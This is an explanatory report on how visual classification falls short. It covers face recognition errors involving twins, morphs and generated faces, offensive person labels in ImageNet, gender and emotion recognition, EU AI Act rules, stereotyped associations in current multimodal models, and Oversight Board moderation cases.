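| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best miss rate (%) | Median miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
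| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Visa and border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| The same, with the head turned at least 45° further in one | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 3.85 |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28 | 4.70 |
| Border and unattended kiosk photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34 | 13.17 |

### What a match is worth

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested NIST's collection of algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. Some images came from US travel and immigration records, and the rest from Twins Days, a festival where researchers photographed volunteers between 2010 and 2018. The team set each algorithm's threshold so that it would falsely match 1 in 10,000 pairs of same-sex strangers in a large set of mugshots.

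At that threshold, one of the most accurate algorithms missed 0.21% of same-person mugshot pairs but falsely matched 99.6% of identical twins. Some of the few twin pairs it told apart had photographs that differed because of things like hats. Algorithms that did better on mugshots were no better at telling twins apart, and the handful with low false match rates for identical twins also failed to match photographs of the same person.

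These rates show how strongly a match supports the claim that two photographs show the same person. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

ratio = P(match if same person) / P(match if different people)

The numerator is 1 − 0.0021, or 0.9979. The denominator depends on who the other person might be:

| Who the other person might be | False match rate | Support for "same person" |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger of the same sex | 0.0001 | about 10,000 to 1 |
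| A fraternal twin of the other sex | 0.029 | about 34 to 1 |
| A fraternal twin of the same sex | 0.812 | about 1.2 to 1 |
| An identical twin | 0.996 | about 1 to 1 |

The miss rate comes from mugshots and the twin rates come from the festival, so the calculation mixes two kinds of photograph. This hardly affects the last row, because even an algorithm that never missed a same-person pair would have a ratio of only 1/0.996, or 1.004.

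An investigator multiplies the ratio by the odds before the comparison. Suppose a camera filmed a thief who must be one of two identical twins, and the other evidence favours neither. A match with one twin's photograph leaves the odds at about 1 to 1. There is still a fact about which twin was there, and fingerprints or a phone record might reveal it.

The false match rate for strangers also needs careful reading because it varies with age, sex and region of birth, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. The report says false matches occur even with excellent photographs, mainly because faces are anatomically similar. Grother's slides show one algorithm with an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 for pairs from eastern Europe, but about 1 in 1,600 for pairs within some other regions. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1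 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that such differences remained in September.

Searching a database weakens the evidence further. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a search of 12 million mugshots would return about 1,200 strangers. Police often have the software return a fixed number of top candidates instead, whatever their scores. If the person they want isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, and someone has to notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to misidentifications by the software as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant, which was enough to show the match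 was wrong without refining the concept of identity.

### Freckles that the software ignores

Identical twins may be hard for software to tell apart even when their photographs contain enough information to distinguish them. For *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected web photographs of 80 pairs of celebrity twins, with 12 pictures of each person. From these they made 21,120 image pairs, half showing the same person twice and half showing both twins. The best of 12 publicly available face matchers classified 76.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

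This is compatible with a false match rate of 99%. NIST chose its threshold to reject strangers, and twins easily score above it. Zang and colleagues chose theirs using other twins in the collection, so it fell in the much higher range of scores where twins differ. If the errors were evenly divided, a match at this threshold would favour "same person" over "identical twin" by about 3 to 1 (0.765/0.235).

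In 43 of the 80 pairs, a mole, freckle or other skin mark could distinguish the twins. A mark below the left eye, for example, distinguished Lech Kaczyński, a former president of Poland, from his brother Jarosław, a former prime minister. To test whether a leading matcher used such marks, the researchers erased them from the photographs of one twin in each of three pairs. The scores barely changed, and the distance between the vectors for an original photograph and its edited copy was close to zero.

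Training probably explains much of this. Developers commonly flip training photographs left to right at random, so the network sees the same mole on both cheeks and learns to ignore which side it is on. But retraining without the flips raised accuracy only to 78.6%, not a statistically significant improvement. Identical twins are also likely to make up far less than 1% of the people in a training set, so a network gains little by learning to tell them apart.

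People can do better with sharper photographs and more time. In an earlier experiment that Zang and colleagues describe, 25 people looked at sharper photographs from Twins Days for as long as they liked and averaged 93%. They cited moles, scars or freckles for over 40% of the pairs they got right, but only 15% of those they got wrong. In another study, however, an algorithm beat nearly all of 87 students. Nguyen (2026), in *AHAN*, trained a network to examine separate parts of the face and differences between its two sides, using each person's twin as a distractor. The network reached 92.3% on a set of twin photographs, compared with 88.9% for earlier methods.

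Iris patterns also seem to differ between identical twins about as much as between strangers, and detailed sequencing can find mutations that one twin has and the other lacks. But these differences don't make the twins two people, since the twins were two people before either had a freckle and would still be two if no test could tell them apart.

### Wrong identities in the records

A definite answer helps a tester only if it is on record. Zang and colleagues favoured celebrities whose identities they could confirm, such as twins who played for different sports teams. They also favoured twins with visible distinguishing marks, which helps with labelling but may make the twins in the collection easier to tell apart than twins in general.

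NIST found mistakes in the Twins Days records. Some listed person A as the twin of B but B as the twin of C, and others listed A as B's fraternal twin but B as A's identical twin. Hanaoka and colleagues left out the affected photographs. Some participants had also received new identification numbers when they came back in a later year. When an algorithm correctly matched two photographs of such a person, NIST's scoring counted it as a false match between strangers.

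Grother reports the same problem, one person under two identities, in a collection of 12 million mugshots. Even a few such errors matter when false matches are rare. If a share e of the supposed different-person pairs actually show one person, then:

measured false match rate = (1 − e) × true false match rate + e × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose an algorithm's actual false match rate is one in a million, and one in a million of the pairs labelled as different people show the same person. The algorithm will match nearly all of these mislabelled pairs, so its measured false match rate will be about two in a million.

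A photograph can also contain the face of someone other than the person on record. NIST's test images have included tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the subject. NIST (2021) reported that a change involving these images and profile views lowered miss rates for all the algorithms.

Wrong records may partly explain why progress on mugshots has slowed, because a better algorithm can't correct them. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, found that accuracy on mugshots had barely changed in three years, while errors in comparing visa and border photographs had fallen by about a third. Ageing doesn't seem to be the main remaining problem for the best algorithms, since the best miss rate in the October 2026 results was no higher for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart than for mugshots in general. Poor photographs and injuries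 could account for some of the misses, and the published rates don't separate these from misses caused by wrong records.

All these mistakes are label errors in the strict sense. A woman with two identification numbers is still one person, and investigators could in principle correct the record by tracing where each photograph came from.

### One photograph that matches two people

A morph is a single picture made by blending photographs of two or more faces. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH*, describe how people can use one to share a passport. An accomplice applies with a blend of their own face and someone else's. If the passport office accepts the picture, the passport is genuine, and both people may be able to travel on it because the picture resembles each of them closely enough to pass border guards and face recognition software. This works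 best when the two are of the same sex and similar in age and race.

To measure how often morphs fool face recognition software, NIST calculates the share that match both contributors. NIST's *FATE MORPH* treats those matches as incorrect. If "match" means "same person", they cannot both be correct, because the person in the morph would be both Anna and Beth, who are different people. But if "match" means "similar enough to pass the threshold", both can be correct, because a picture can closely resemble two women who look little like each other.

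An investigation can usually establish what happened. Officers can take a new photograph of the traveller and look for a scar, mole or ear shape that doesn't match the passport. They can inspect the image file for traces of editing software, or compare the traveller's fingerprints with any stored in the passport. Another clue is a similarity score that falls between the usual ranges for the same person and for different people, although ageing or a poor photograph can also produce such a score. NIST has begun testing software that tries to recover the original faces from a morph.

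Even if officers investigate and learn that the picture is an even blend of Anna and Beth, the question "Which of them is this a photograph of?" has no good answer. It falsely presupposes that the picture shows exactly one person, just as asking when a man stopped smoking falsely presupposes that he smoked, if he never did. This isn't a borderline case of personal identity, because Anna and Beth are clearly two people and everyone knows which one is standing at the border.

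The phrase "photograph of Anna" is still somewhat vague. An editor could blend in 1% of Beth's face, then 2%, and so on up to 100%. At 1% the result is surely still a photograph of Anna, much like an ordinary retouched portrait. At 50% it isn't simply a photograph of her, and no exact percentage marks the change. A passport office could set a limit, or avoid choosing one by banning all blending.

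The phrase may also have open texture. In an ordinary portrait, the person who posed is also the person whose features appear, so speakers had little need to decide which of these made it a photograph of her. Blending software can separate the two, much as reproductive medicine separated the two roles of a mother. If a woman poses for a portrait and then replaces half of her features with another woman's, people could reasonably decide to call the result a photograph of both women, of neither, or of the one who posed, but their decision would not change who either woman is.

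### Faces of people who never existed

Image generators can produce convincing portraits of people who do not exist. If a fraudster puts one on an identity card, the question "Who is this?" again has a false presupposition. The generated face might closely resemble a real woman in another country, but resemblance alone would not make it a photograph of her.

Zang and colleagues estimate that a face matcher might need 60,000 to 200,000 pairs of twins to learn to tell twins apart, so they hoped to use generated portraits as training data. They asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for pictures of Karrie and Karla Bowyer, imaginary identical twins aged about 35. By the matcher's measurements, two of Grok's pictures of "Karrie" were typically no more alike than a picture of "Karrie" and one of "Karla".

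For real twins, such a result would mean that the software had missed a difference between them. These two women were invented, so no earlier fact about them could make one grouping of the pictures correct. The researchers chose, in their prompts, which name went with each picture. A developer who trains a matcher on invented people can reasonably use such names as ground truth, but then "same person" means only "generated under the same name".

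A border officer can avoid the false presupposition by asking whether the passport photograph is an unaltered image of the traveller and nobody else. For an even blend or a generated face, the answer is no. Philosophers have imagined cases, such as a person who divides into two, in which even a complete history might not settle who is who, but the disputed photographs in NIST's tests are not such cases.

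## Labels for kinds of people in ImageNet and WordNet

The 1,000-class version of ImageNet has only three classes for people: scuba diver, baseball player and bridegroom. The full collection of more than 21,000 synsets once had 2,832 for people. Many were jobs or sports, but others were insults, moral judgments or facts about a person that a photograph can't show. *Excavating AI*, an essay Crawford and Paglen published online in September 2019, describes a child in sunglasses labeled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", a man eating a sandwich labeled "selfish person", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labeled "snob".

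### How insults became image labels

The psychologists and linguists who compiled WordNet had good reason to include insults, since readers may need to look one up and defining a word is different from calling someone by it. ImageNet's builders turned the entries into labels, which apply the words to particular people. In 2009 they removed entries whose definitions contained a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur", but many offensive entries had no warning.

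The workers' votes on each picture often failed to keep out categories that nobody can recognize by sight, for two reasons given in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019). Search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, so a search for "Bahamian" finds people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Workers also tended to say yes, as they did with objects, so some of these categories got through when there were enough candidate pictures.

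### ImageNet Roulette and Lyons's reply

To publicise the labels, media scholar Kate Crawford and artist Trevor Paglen made ImageNet Roulette, a website where people could upload a photograph of themselves. The software looked for faces, and a classifier trained only on ImageNet's person categories gave each one a label such as "kleptomaniac". In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls the project a provocation. It showed what the label list contained, but not that anyone was using such a classifier to make decisions about people.

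Crawford and Paglen argue that datasets like ImageNet rest on the assumption that every concept has an essence and that the essence is visible. They apply this argument to the label "corn" as well as to "losers". It is strong for "losers" but much weaker for "corn", since an ear of maize has features that anyone can see and a botanist can check. They also say that nouns range from the descriptive to the judgemental, which is a reason to treat these two labels differently.

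Michael Lyons shares Crawford and Paglen's broad aims but objects to how they pursued them. He helped create JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions, which their essay uses as its first example of a training set. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, says his team took the photographs in 1996 to study how people perceive expressions, and described them as posed, not as records of what the women felt. Other researchers later used them to train software. He also accuses Crawford and Paglen of a double standard, because they criticised datasets of people who had not consented and then exhibited the JAFFE photographs without asking the women. A photograph showing one of the women's faces went on sale at Getty Images.

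The complaint about consent is hard to answer. The complaint about JAFFE's purpose matters less, because software trained to read emotions from posed faces has the same weakness whatever the photographer intended. Neither is a defense of ImageNet's person labels.

### What survived the cleaning

Yang's team, which included some of ImageNet's original creators, began cleaning ImageNet in 2018, before the essay appeared. The team disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019.

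Twelve graduate students sorted the synsets into three groups by reading them and their definitions, without judging pictures. "Offensive" covered slurs, obscenities and other labels that are insulting in any context. "Sensitive" covered labels that could offend if misapplied, such as those for religion or sexual orientation. The rest were "safe". The students were told to reject a synset if they could think of any reason not to include it.

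Mechanical Turk workers then rated how easily they could picture a member of each safe synset, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team collected ratings until three in a row fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ratings. The team recommended against training on any synset that scored below 4.

| Reason for removal | Synsets removed | Synsets left | Examples removed |
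|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 438 | 2,394 | slurs, obscenities |
| Sensitive | 1,155 | 1,239 | orphan, separatist, Zen Buddhist |
| Hard to picture | 1,081 | 158 | vegetarian, policyholder, epidemiologist |

The paper gives only a combined total of 1,593 for the first two rows. The split comes from an announcement in which Yang and colleagues count 2,394 synsets as safe or sensitive.

The last filter measured how easily people can imagine a category, not how easily they can recognise it. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, "rock star" 4.86 and "bookworm" 3.77. "Daughter" probably scored so high because people can easily picture a daughter they know. But every woman is a daughter, so applying the label to someone in a picture only identifies her as female.

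Yang and colleagues also trained a network on 143 of the safe synsets. It correctly classified 63.8% of test pictures for synsets that were easy to imagine and 53.0% for the others. High accuracy did not always mean a category was visible. The network scored 89% on "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) because many of the pictures showed old artefacts. It scored only 40% on "bridegroom", mainly because the full ImageNet has two synsets with that name, one for a man at his own wedding and one for a man who has recently married.

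ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 person synsets, which would leave 130, but Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, counted 158 in the new version. These include "friend" and "stranger", which can both apply to the same person, depending on who is looking. Luccioni and Crawford also found that 25,593 pictures from the removed labels were still in the dataset under other labels. Some pictures from "lover", for example, are now under "bosom". Many pictures in the "model" category were pornographic, which the students who reviewed the labels could not have noticed from the word alone.

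The cleaned version has also had few users. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 publicly available models trained on some form of the full dataset. Twenty of them were released after the cleaned version, but only one of the 65 used it.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset had the same problem. Researchers at MIT and New York University built it in 2006 by copying more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet and automatically downloading pictures for each, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) audited its labels in *Large image datasets* and found racial and sexual slurs. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with the N-word, and other labels included "rape suspect", according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*.

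The creators apologised, took the dataset offline and asked people to delete their copies. In their statement, which The Next Web (2020) reproduced, they blamed the automatic use of WordNet's nouns. They also said people could not reliably check the collection by hand because it was too large and its 32-by-32-pixel pictures were too small. CIFAR-10, the source of the photographs in the voting experiments described earlier, came from this collection, but its ten classes are all animals and vehicles.

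Prabhu and Birhane call this inheritance of bad categories the WordNet effect. In another dataset, Tencent ML-Images, they found at least 315 of the 1,593 synsets that Yang's team had rejected, including "bad person" and "orphan". They also warned that new labels would not fix everything. Using reverse image search, they could identify women in ImageNet's swimwear pictures, some of whom a stranger had photographed on a beach without their consent.

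### A slur, a debt and a verdict

These labels fail for different reasons, so they need different remedies.

A racial slur can pick out the same people as a neutral word. Applying the slur to a member of that group can still wrong them, because using the word endorses contempt for the group, and better evidence about the person's ancestry would not change that. A neutral name for the group is usually available, but Yang's students classed such names as sensitive, and ancestry is often impossible to tell from a photograph. The slur should be removed, and the neutral category needs a separate justification, since "person" is enough for most purposes.

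The label "debtor" need not be an insult, and a person's loan agreement can make it correct. A photo doesn't show a person's debts or a sidewinder's ancestry, but sidewinders share features that a classifier can learn. Debtors don't look alike, and a woman looks the same after she repays her loan. Even if a team checked every label against bank records, a classifier would have little to learn except clues such as clothing, which would mislead it about wealthy people with mortgages. The category belongs in a bank's records, and a picture could instead be labeled with what it shows, such as "woman at a desk".

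"Loser" is harder to classify because the word also has a factual use, as when the score of a tennis match determines the loser. WordNet defines the insult in seemingly factual terms, as a person with a record of failing. But everyone has failed at something, and no record can establish which failures matter or how many make someone a loser. Two people could know a man's whole life and still disagree because one thinks less of him. The category has no members apart from such judgements, so no more accurate label could replace it. A researcher studying prejudice might still record that three of five viewers called the man a loser, as data about the viewers.

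Some labels fail in more than one way. "Kleptomaniac" names a real psychiatric condition that a photograph can't show, and it is also insulting when applied to a woman lying on a beach towel. None of these failures depends on an unforeseen case, so they aren't evidence of open texture.

### Gender and emotion

Gender and emotion are harder cases than "debtor" because faces provide some evidence of both. UTKFace, a dataset of over 20,000 faces, labels every person as male or female. Crawford and Paglen object that this assumes a photograph can reveal gender identity. When Yang's team labelled ImageNet's people, they instead recorded perceived gender, with "unsure" as a third option. A survey can establish what viewers perceive, which is enough to find out whether pictures of programmers mostly seem to show men. The team did not publish the labels for individual pictures, because a wrong label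 could distress the person shown.

In "How Computers See Gender" (2019), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues tested how commercial services classified gender in photographs of people who had stated their gender in a hashtag. The services correctly classified about 98% of women and men who did not describe themselves as transgender, but labeled trans men as women up to 38% of the time. They misclassified every non-binary person because their only labels were male and female.

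Some mistakes have a technical cause. In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found error rates in gender classification of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. More varied training pictures can reduce that gap. They can't make a person's gender identity visible when it differs from what viewers assume, but an application that needs this information can ask the person for it.

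Three labels are easy to confuse in emotion recognition. "Scowling" describes a face, "posing anger" describes what a person photographed for the JAFFE dataset was asked to do, and "angry" describes a feeling. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence in "Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" (2019) and concluded that facial movements are not a reliable guide to feelings. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating.

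Suppose that people are angry 5% of the time and scowl for 30% of that time, but also scowl for 5% of the time when they are not angry. Then the chance that a scowling person is angry is:

P(angry if scowling) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.24

Software that detected every scowl perfectly and reported anger would be wrong about three times out of four.

Psychologists still disagree about how universal facial expressions are. Lyons points to a survey in which most emotion researchers accepted some of the main views of Paul Ekman, the best-known defender of universal expressions. But even if people everywhere recognise a scowl as a sign of anger, it doesn't follow that angry people usually scowl or that scowling people are usually angry. "Scowling" is therefore a better label than "angry" for a photograph of a scowling person, and a clear photograph can support it.

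### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes a similar distinction. Its rules on emotion recognition cover software that infers feelings or intentions from biometric data such as faces and voices, but not software that only detects a smile or a frown, or software that detects pain or tiredness. Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons.

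A separate ban, in force since the same date, covers software that categorises individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender is not on this list. The ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a team may still be able to label faces by race to check whether a dataset is balanced.

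The Act generally treats emotion recognition and the categorisation of people by protected traits as high-risk where they remain legal, and requires measures such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to tell people when they are exposed to them, with some exceptions for law enforcement.

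### What current models do when asked

A model that refuses to name a sensitive trait can still use stereotypes about it. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested 2025 image models from Google and OpenAI on AI-generated faces. Both consistently refused to say whether a person was gay or straight, and they refused over 90% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay. But when asked to make a face look gay or straight, Google's model almost always complied, and OpenAI's refused only 17% to 30% of requests, depending on the set of faces.

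A separate classifier distinguished the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy, compared with about 50% when both groups came from the same request. Both models also complied with over 97% of requests to make people look as if they did or didn't have a criminal record.

Complying with these requests almost requires using a stereotype, so it is weak evidence that a model would treat a real face the same way. In a more worrying follow-up test, Datta and colleagues showed the models the altered pictures without mentioning the original request, and asked for a sketch of each person as a character in a novel. Jobs in fashion and theatre were more common for the "gay" pictures, and football was more common for the "straight" ones.

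Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, used forced choices to reveal such associations in four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model sees two generated faces that differ in one adjustable feature and chooses the one that better fits a word such as "criminal" or "trustworthy". The chosen face stays, another feature changes, and the process repeats 2,000 times. The researchers assume that the model chooses the new face with probability:

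P(new) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(current) − u(new)))

Here u is the model's score for how well a face fits the word. If the new face scores one point higher, the model chooses it about 73% of the time, so over many rounds the method favours faces that the model associates with the word. Cherep and colleagues report both familiar biases and associations that direct questions had not revealed. Because the method measures only associations, it doesn't show whether a model would call someone a criminal if it were free to decline.

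A correct answer can also rest on the wrong evidence. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) tested 27 models on rating people's personalities from videos. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both rated a young man talking about video-editing software as low in extraversion, which matched the ground truth, but only Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the supporting cues. The study's "prejudice rate", which tracks correct ratings based on wrong cues, was 69.7% for GPT-4o, 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 15.5% for GPT-5.5 and 10.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ordinary accuracy scores would hide these differences because they count a matching rating as correct whatever cues the model used.

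## Automated moderation of nudity, violence and hateful symbols

A post wrongly labeled "sexual" or "hateful" can be deleted. Platforms receive too many pictures for people to consider each one carefully, so their policies often replace questions about meaning with questions about visible features. "Is a nipple visible?" is a perceptual question, and two people looking at a clear photograph will nearly always agree on the answer. They may still disagree about evaluative questions, such as "Is this sexual?" or "Does this glorify Nazism?", after seeing everything there is to see. Using perceptual questions in place of evaluative ones makes decisions faster and more consistent, but the answers sometimes differ.

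### How a platform decides to remove a picture

A policy team writes a rule, reviewers label posts under it, and developers train a classifier on those labels. The classifier then predicts how likely each new post is to break the rule. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes its system in *How enforcement technology works* (2022). One model makes this prediction, and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Users can also report posts, and Meta's software settles some of these reports without human review.

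The simplest version has two thresholds. The platform removes posts that score above the higher one, leaves up posts that score below the lower one, and has people review the rest. Where to put a threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose p is the probability that a post breaks the rule, W is the cost of removing a permitted post, and M is the cost of missing a forbidden one. On average, removing the post costs (1 − p)W and leaving it up costs pM, so removal is the cheaper choice when:

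p > W / (W + M)

A moderation system should remove a photograph when the probability that it breaks the rules exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a miss, which can't be determined from photographs. It is 0.8 if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, and 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal.

The model's score predicts how reviewers would judge a post, because the model learned from their decisions. Like a soft label, a middling score doesn't show whether the picture is unclear or reviewers disagree about the rule. If they disagree about the rule, sending the post to another reviewer adds another opinion without resolving the disagreement.

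A borderline case can therefore be decided when the policy is written, when examples are labelled, when the threshold is set, during review or on appeal. The cases below went wrong at different stages.

### A breast cancer poster

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture made up of eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms. Five showed uncovered female nipples. A nudity classifier detected the post, and Instagram removed it without human review. The user appealed, and the case reached the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation and whose rulings on individual posts are binding.

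The rule banned uncovered female nipples, with exceptions that included breast cancer awareness. In *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, decided in January 2021, the Oversight Board found that the post fell squarely within that exception. The classifier had correctly detected visible nipples, but the system had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", printed on the picture in Portuguese. The company had already restored the post in December, after the October awareness campaign had ended.

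Anyone who could read the poster could have classified it easily, so the fault was in the automation, not the concept of nudity. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, the company improved its detection of such text in July 2021. In one 30-day period in early 2023, the change helped send to human review 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

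The mistake still recurred, and the Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* describes one case, an animated video that taught women to check for lumps. A user posted the video in 2014, and Meta removed it nine years later, then restored it under the same exception. The rule covered imagery of "real nude adults", so it was also unclear whether it applied to a cartoon breast, a question the Board did not discuss. Meta had declined an earlier recommendation to guarantee that people could appeal to a human when software removed their posts for nudity.

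### Covered breasts as a "suggestive pose"

The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) concerns two Instagram posts by a transgender and non-binary couple in the United States. In the first picture, both were bare-chested with tape over their nipples. In the second, one partner was clothed and the other covered their nipples with their hands. The captions said that one partner would soon have surgery to create a flatter chest and that the couple were raising money for it.

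Moderators reached different conclusions about the same posts. Three users reported the first post and moderators left it up, but after a fourth report another moderator removed it. Moderators cleared the second post twice before a third moderator removed it. Both removals were for sexual solicitation, and human reviewers at Meta upheld both on appeal.

The public rule required an implicit offer of or request for sex, and a sexually suggestive element. Meta's internal guidance translated these into features that reviewers could spot quickly. A link to a fundraising or subscription page could count as the offer, and breasts covered by hands or objects counted as a suggestive pose. A post could meet both criteria without anyone offering sex. Meta gave the Board the example of a model who poses for a picture and tags the photographer as credit. Meta called the two removals errors and said that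 reviewers sometimes applied its guidance in an overly technical way. This is a little unfair to the reviewers, since the guidance had them check for listed features instead of judging intent.

The separate nudity policy allowed covered nipples, so the same tape made a picture acceptable under one policy and suggestive under the other. Visibility alone did not decide whether a picture broke the nudity rule, because the rule covered only *female* nipples. Meta allowed visible nipples if the post made clear that the person was non-binary, but would have removed the same picture if a woman had posted it as a woman. When the context did not make the person's gender clear, reviewers had to go by appearance and apply the stricter rule if the person looked female.

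The Board asked for clear criteria that did not discriminate by sex or gender. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, Meta agreed to review its nudity policy internally and promised to bring its private guidance on solicitation into line with the public rule. It said it relied on detailed lists because it had not found a definition of "sexualization" that worked across cultures and that reviewers could apply to large numbers of posts.

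Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* still lists specific things that are banned. These include visible female nipples outside certain contexts, such as breastfeeding, protest and health, and squeezing breasts, defined as a grabbing motion with curved fingers that leaves marks and clearly changes the breast's shape. Reviewers can check for curved fingers without deciding whether a picture is erotic. Meta made that judgment when it wrote the policy, and looking at the picture again won't resolve a disagreement with it.

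### The photograph of Kim Phuc

In 1972 Nick Ut photographed Phan Thi Kim Phuc, a naked girl burned by napalm, as she fled an attack in Vietnam. The picture won a Pulitzer Prize. In 2016 Facebook removed it from the Norwegian author Tom Egeland's post about war photography, and then from the page of Norway's prime minister, who had posted it in protest. DW's *Facebook reverses 'napalm girl' decision* (2016) reports that the company restored it on 9 September, saying that its historical importance outweighed the value of removing it.

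According to WAMC's *With napalm girl Facebook humans not algorithms struggle to be editor* (2016), a person reported the post containing the "napalm girl" photograph, and an employee, not a classifier, deleted it. The case had been foreseen, and the employee applied the rule as taught. Toh (2016), in *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform’s Biggest Content Controversies*, reports that trainers had used this photograph to teach moderators what to remove, because it showed a naked child, in distress, who had not consented.

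No one disputed that the girl was naked or thought the photograph was sexual. The dispute was over whether its importance as a record of war should override a rule that protects children, and senior executives decided that it should. One of them, Justin Osofsky, wrote that there was often "no clear line" between violent or nude images of historic significance and other such images. Although that line is vague, the executives did not treat this photograph as a borderline case once they had considered its significance, which the original rule had not allowed moderators to do.

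Moderation of violence has the same difficulty. A news photograph, a still from a war film and a screenshot from a video game can all show a man bleeding on the ground. Whether anyone was hurt is a fact, though the picture may not show it. Production records could show that the blood in the film was paint, but they wouldn't settle which of the pictures a platform should show to a 13-year-old. Only the news photograph has a real victim, but it may also be the picture that the platform has the best reason to keep up.

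### Three lists of symbols

A swastika on a flag at a neo-Nazi march expresses support for Nazism. The same shape can illustrate a history lesson, decorate a Hindu temple or appear crossed out on a protester's placard. Detecting the shape is useful but doesn't establish what the picture means.

In 2020, Douwe Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built an early test of this problem, the Hateful Memes Challenge, from 10,000 memes. Many came in near-identical pairs, where changing the picture or the caption made a hateful meme harmless. For example, "Look how many people love you" is cruel over a picture of an empty desert but kind over one of a cheering crowd. The best model in the original paper classified 64.7% of the memes correctly, compared with 84.7% for people. The model scores are now out of date, but the human score still shows that people who could see the whole meme disagreed with the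 official label about 15% of the time.

The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) reveals that Meta keeps three lists of such symbols. A very short one contains notorious symbols that designated groups use heavily, and moderators treat these as violations in themselves. A much longer list contains symbols that appear mostly in connection with such groups or their ideologies. Moderators remove these too, unless the context is one that the policy allows, such as political discussion. The last list, also very short, contains symbols with common innocent uses. Specialists judge these by context, but if one appears without any context or caption, Meta removes it by default, without deciding what the poster meant.

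The Board considered three Instagram posts:

| Post | Symbol and list | Other evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman's face, partly covered by a scarf | Kolovrat, second list | "Slavic Army", Slavic pride, a hope that "their people will wake up" | Removed, with the Board divided |
| Selfies of a woman | Odal rune, third list | an iron cross with a swastika, "Defend Europe" with an assault rifle | Removed |
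| Drawings of a rune around a sword | Odal rune, third list | a neutral history of the rune, a quotation about blood and fate, prints for sale | Left up |

The kolovrat is a type of swastika. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) notes that neo-Nazis use it, but so do some pagans without apparent extremist intent. Meta removed the first post for referring to a hateful ideology. A majority of the Board agreed with the removal, but because they found that the post glorified white nationalism. A minority thought it did neither, because Slavic pride also has cultural and historical meanings.

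Nobody disputed which symbol was in the picture or what the caption said. Some of the disagreement may come from not knowing what the user meant by "wake up", since the user sent the Board no statement. But the members also disagreed about how closely Slavic pride is tied to white nationalism, which one user's statement would not settle. For the second post, the Board stressed that the clues together amounted to explicit glorification, though each might not be enough alone. It didn't say how many clues are needed for a violation, and a rule that did would be easy to evade.

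### What image safety classifiers get wrong

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 web photographs and AI-generated pictures. Two of three researchers labelled each picture as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, using the definitions in an OpenAI content policy, and the third broke ties. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.47, which, given how common each label was, corresponds to two annotators agreeing on roughly two pictures in three. Although the annotators were colleagues using the same definitions, they disagreed often enough that the benchmark's ground truth for many pictures is a majority vote.

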